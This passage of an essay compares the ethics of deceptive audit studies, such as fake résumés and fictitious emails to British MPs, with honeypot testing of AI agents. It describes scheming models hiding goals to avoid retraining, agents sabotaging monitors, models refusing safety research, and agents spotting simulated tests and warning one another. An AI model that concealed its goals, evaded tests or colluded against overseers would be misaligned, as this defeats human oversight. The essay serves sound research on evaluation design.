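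Prompted model organisms could help check the design. One of the organisms in *AutoHoney* had the goal of promoting mechanical pencils. If such a model rated pencil-related assignments higher only when the ratings had consequences, the reward would have affected its answers. But this result would not show that an ordinary model has a goal that a tester could reward.

Even a model with goals of its own might not answer honestly. A scheming model that admitted it would sabotage a monitor could expect its developer to retrain it, and ten preferred assignments would hardly make up for that. It is in much the same position as the prejudiced employer. The method seems better suited to preferences that a model has no reason to hide, such as those of some Claude models that openly refused to do certain kinds of safety research. The tester would also have to deliver the promised assignments, or the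 test would itself be deceptive.

### Consent, time and displaced applicants

Gaddis and Crabtree (2021) explain in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* that many professional ethics codes allow research without informed consent only if it could not work without deception and does minimal harm. They think audits of discrimination usually meet the first condition, but the second is harder to assess. Fictitious applicants may take callbacks from real ones, and a batch of emails about a current policy could mislead an official about public opinion.

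Vecchione and colleagues point out that reading one more résumé burdens an employer much less than interviewing a live tester, who may also displace a real candidate. The time still adds up in a large study, since Kessler and colleagues cite estimates of 7 to 45 seconds to screen a résumé. At those rates, the 83,643 applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large companies would have taken between about 170 and 1,050 hours to read, or at most six minutes per job. Employers also contacted about 20,000 of the fictitious applicants.

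Crabtree and Dhima (2022), in *Auditing ethics*, propose weighing an audit's burdens against its benefits, and comparing both with what other methods could achieve. An audit that wastes some of an employer's time may be justified if a survey would miss the discrimination. This approach makes sample size an ethical matter as well as a statistical one, because a study that is too large takes up more of people's time than necessary, and one that is too small may take up their time without finding anything.

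Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, propose that researchers compensate the communities a study might affect by donating time or money. Researchers would register the donation in advance and give evidence of it when they publish. They expect this to discourage studies that are excessively large or of little value. The requirement could also tempt researchers with small budgets to run studies too small to be useful, unless reviewers also check the sample size.

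Employers may also complain that correspondence tests entrap them. Zschirnt considers this question in *Research ethics in correspondence testing* and concludes that a carefully planned study can meet most ethical requirements. Entrapment is more of a concern for honeypot tests than for most audits, because an ordinary application does not urge an employer to discriminate, but some testers have an auditor model push an agent towards sabotage.

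### The emails to British MPs

In November and December 2020, researchers sent two short emails from fictitious constituents to each of the 650 members of the British House of Commons. The emails asked how the MP would respond to the economic effects of the pandemic, and the researchers varied the constituent's party, occupation, gender and ethnicity. Their university's ethics committee had first wanted them to tell the MPs in advance. As a compromise, the researchers told the MPs afterwards and let them withdraw their data (Campbell and Bolet, 2021, *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*).

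That message was intended to protect the MPs, but it exposed the study. A quarter of the MPs (161) withdrew, which may have biased the remaining sample because those who answer few emails may have been more likely to leave. The Speaker of the House complained to the university and, according to the BBC's *Fake emails sent to MPs totally unacceptable*, could not see how any responsible researcher had thought the study a good idea. In two earlier audits of British MPs, the researchers had not told the MPs afterwards, and nobody had publicly exposed those audits.

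Campbell and Bolet regret the timing and the distress to MPs' staff, but they defend the method. King's College London's *Public show support for academic research involving MPs* reports that respondents in a survey of more than 8,000 British residents supported such studies even when they involved some deception. In *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents* (2022), the university endorsed an external review's principle that researchers should use deception only when no feasible and rigorous alternative exists.

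Researchers could study some questions without deception. In a 2018 and 2019 study, students wrote to their own MPs about policies, expressing their real opinions, while researchers tracked the replies. The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that MPs were no more likely to answer constituents who agreed with them. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* draws on a British study of this kind to argue that researchers should avoid deception unless they need it.

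Real constituents can also continue the conversation when an MP replies. In the fictitious study, 54% of the MPs who remained asked for a postal address, and the exchange ended there because the researchers didn't respond. But a researcher cannot randomly assign a real person's ethnicity. Campbell and Bolet calculated that they would have needed 1,300 volunteers, who would have had to pretend to be other people for the researchers to control characteristics such as ethnicity.

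### Suspicion as a shared cost

Any suspicion an audit causes also affects later researchers. Experimental economists bar deception partly for this reason. *What is considered deception in experimental economics* explains that deceived subjects may not believe the next researcher's instructions, which may make their decisions unreliable. Gaddis and Crabtree add that ethics boards do not know how many audits are reaching the same people at once, and suggest a central register. Compensating a community with a donation would not help a later researcher whose subjects have stopped believing emails.

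Deceptive audits may also harm real applicants. Kessler and colleagues warn that if fake résumés share some unusual feature, employers may become wary of every résumé that has it. They also suggest that professors who learn about audits could use them as an excuse to ignore students' emails.

The evidence that deception changes later behaviour is mixed. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, deceived some participants and invited them back. Deception affected who returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. A post by the Psychonomic Society, also titled *To deceive or not to deceive*, describes a study in which suspicion had no consistent effect on behaviour. In the study's analysis, the absence of an effect was over 30 times as likely as an effect.

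Both studies are only a rough guide to audits, because a participant who doubts an experimenter's instructions still has to make a choice, while an employer who doubts a résumé can throw it away. Weichselbaumer's Berlin experiment, which followed press coverage of an earlier audit, is a closer comparison, but sending three applications at once may have aroused more suspicion than the publicity did. The row over the emails to MPs shows how badly exposure can damage one study, but nobody has measured whether MPs now answer strangers differently.

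### How models might learn about tests

Few employers read audit studies, but a developer may train its next model on published tests. Slocum and colleagues released the code and transcripts of their reproduction, which lets others check the results but could also let later models learn the scenarios. The model built by Donnelly and colleagues learned its reaction to evaluations from more than 160,000 documents, so a handful of published tests might have much less effect.

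Agents in the reproduction most often guessed that an impossible task was a test of whether they would make up the missing data. They might have learned from published tests that impossible tasks are used this way, or inferred it from the broken tools. To separate these explanations, a tester could write two equally realistic sets of scenarios, publish one chosen at random, and compare how well later models recognise each. The tester would need to keep the unpublished set, and any logs of its test runs, out of training data.

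Agents can also share suspicions directly. In rare cases, GLM 5.3 posted warnings to other agents that parts of the setting seemed simulated. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such messages could build a shared memory and make each agent more aware of the simulation. The other agents were scripted, so the experiment does not show whether a real agent would have believed a warning.

Even rare warnings could matter in a large group. Suppose 50 agents share a workspace and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and posting a warning. The chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. If every agent read and believed it, all 50 would become suspicious. Employers rarely have such a direct way to warn one another.

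The harm to real applicants may also have a counterpart in AI testing, though this is again an inference. A model that has learned to expect tests may mistake a real situation for one. Claude Mythos 5 made this kind of mistake when it treated a real software maintainer as a character in an exercise, though nobody has shown that earlier tests caused it.

Anthropic writes in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to create for real. This position is close to the principle that King's College London endorsed for research on people. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

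Testers can still choose how much to mislead a model. Economists treat explicit falsehoods as clear deception but disagree about whether withholding relevant information counts. Google DeepMind's honeypots in real code mostly involve withholding information, since the files are genuine but the agent isn't told that its edits won't be used. They resemble the letters from real constituents, although those constituents did want an answer.

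The note suggested earlier, which tells an agent that a test is real work, would be an explicit lie. It may be worth using in a few runs to find out how much suspicion affects the results. But if such notes became common in tests, models could learn to ignore them, and a developer might then struggle to convince an agent that a person it is about to harm is real.
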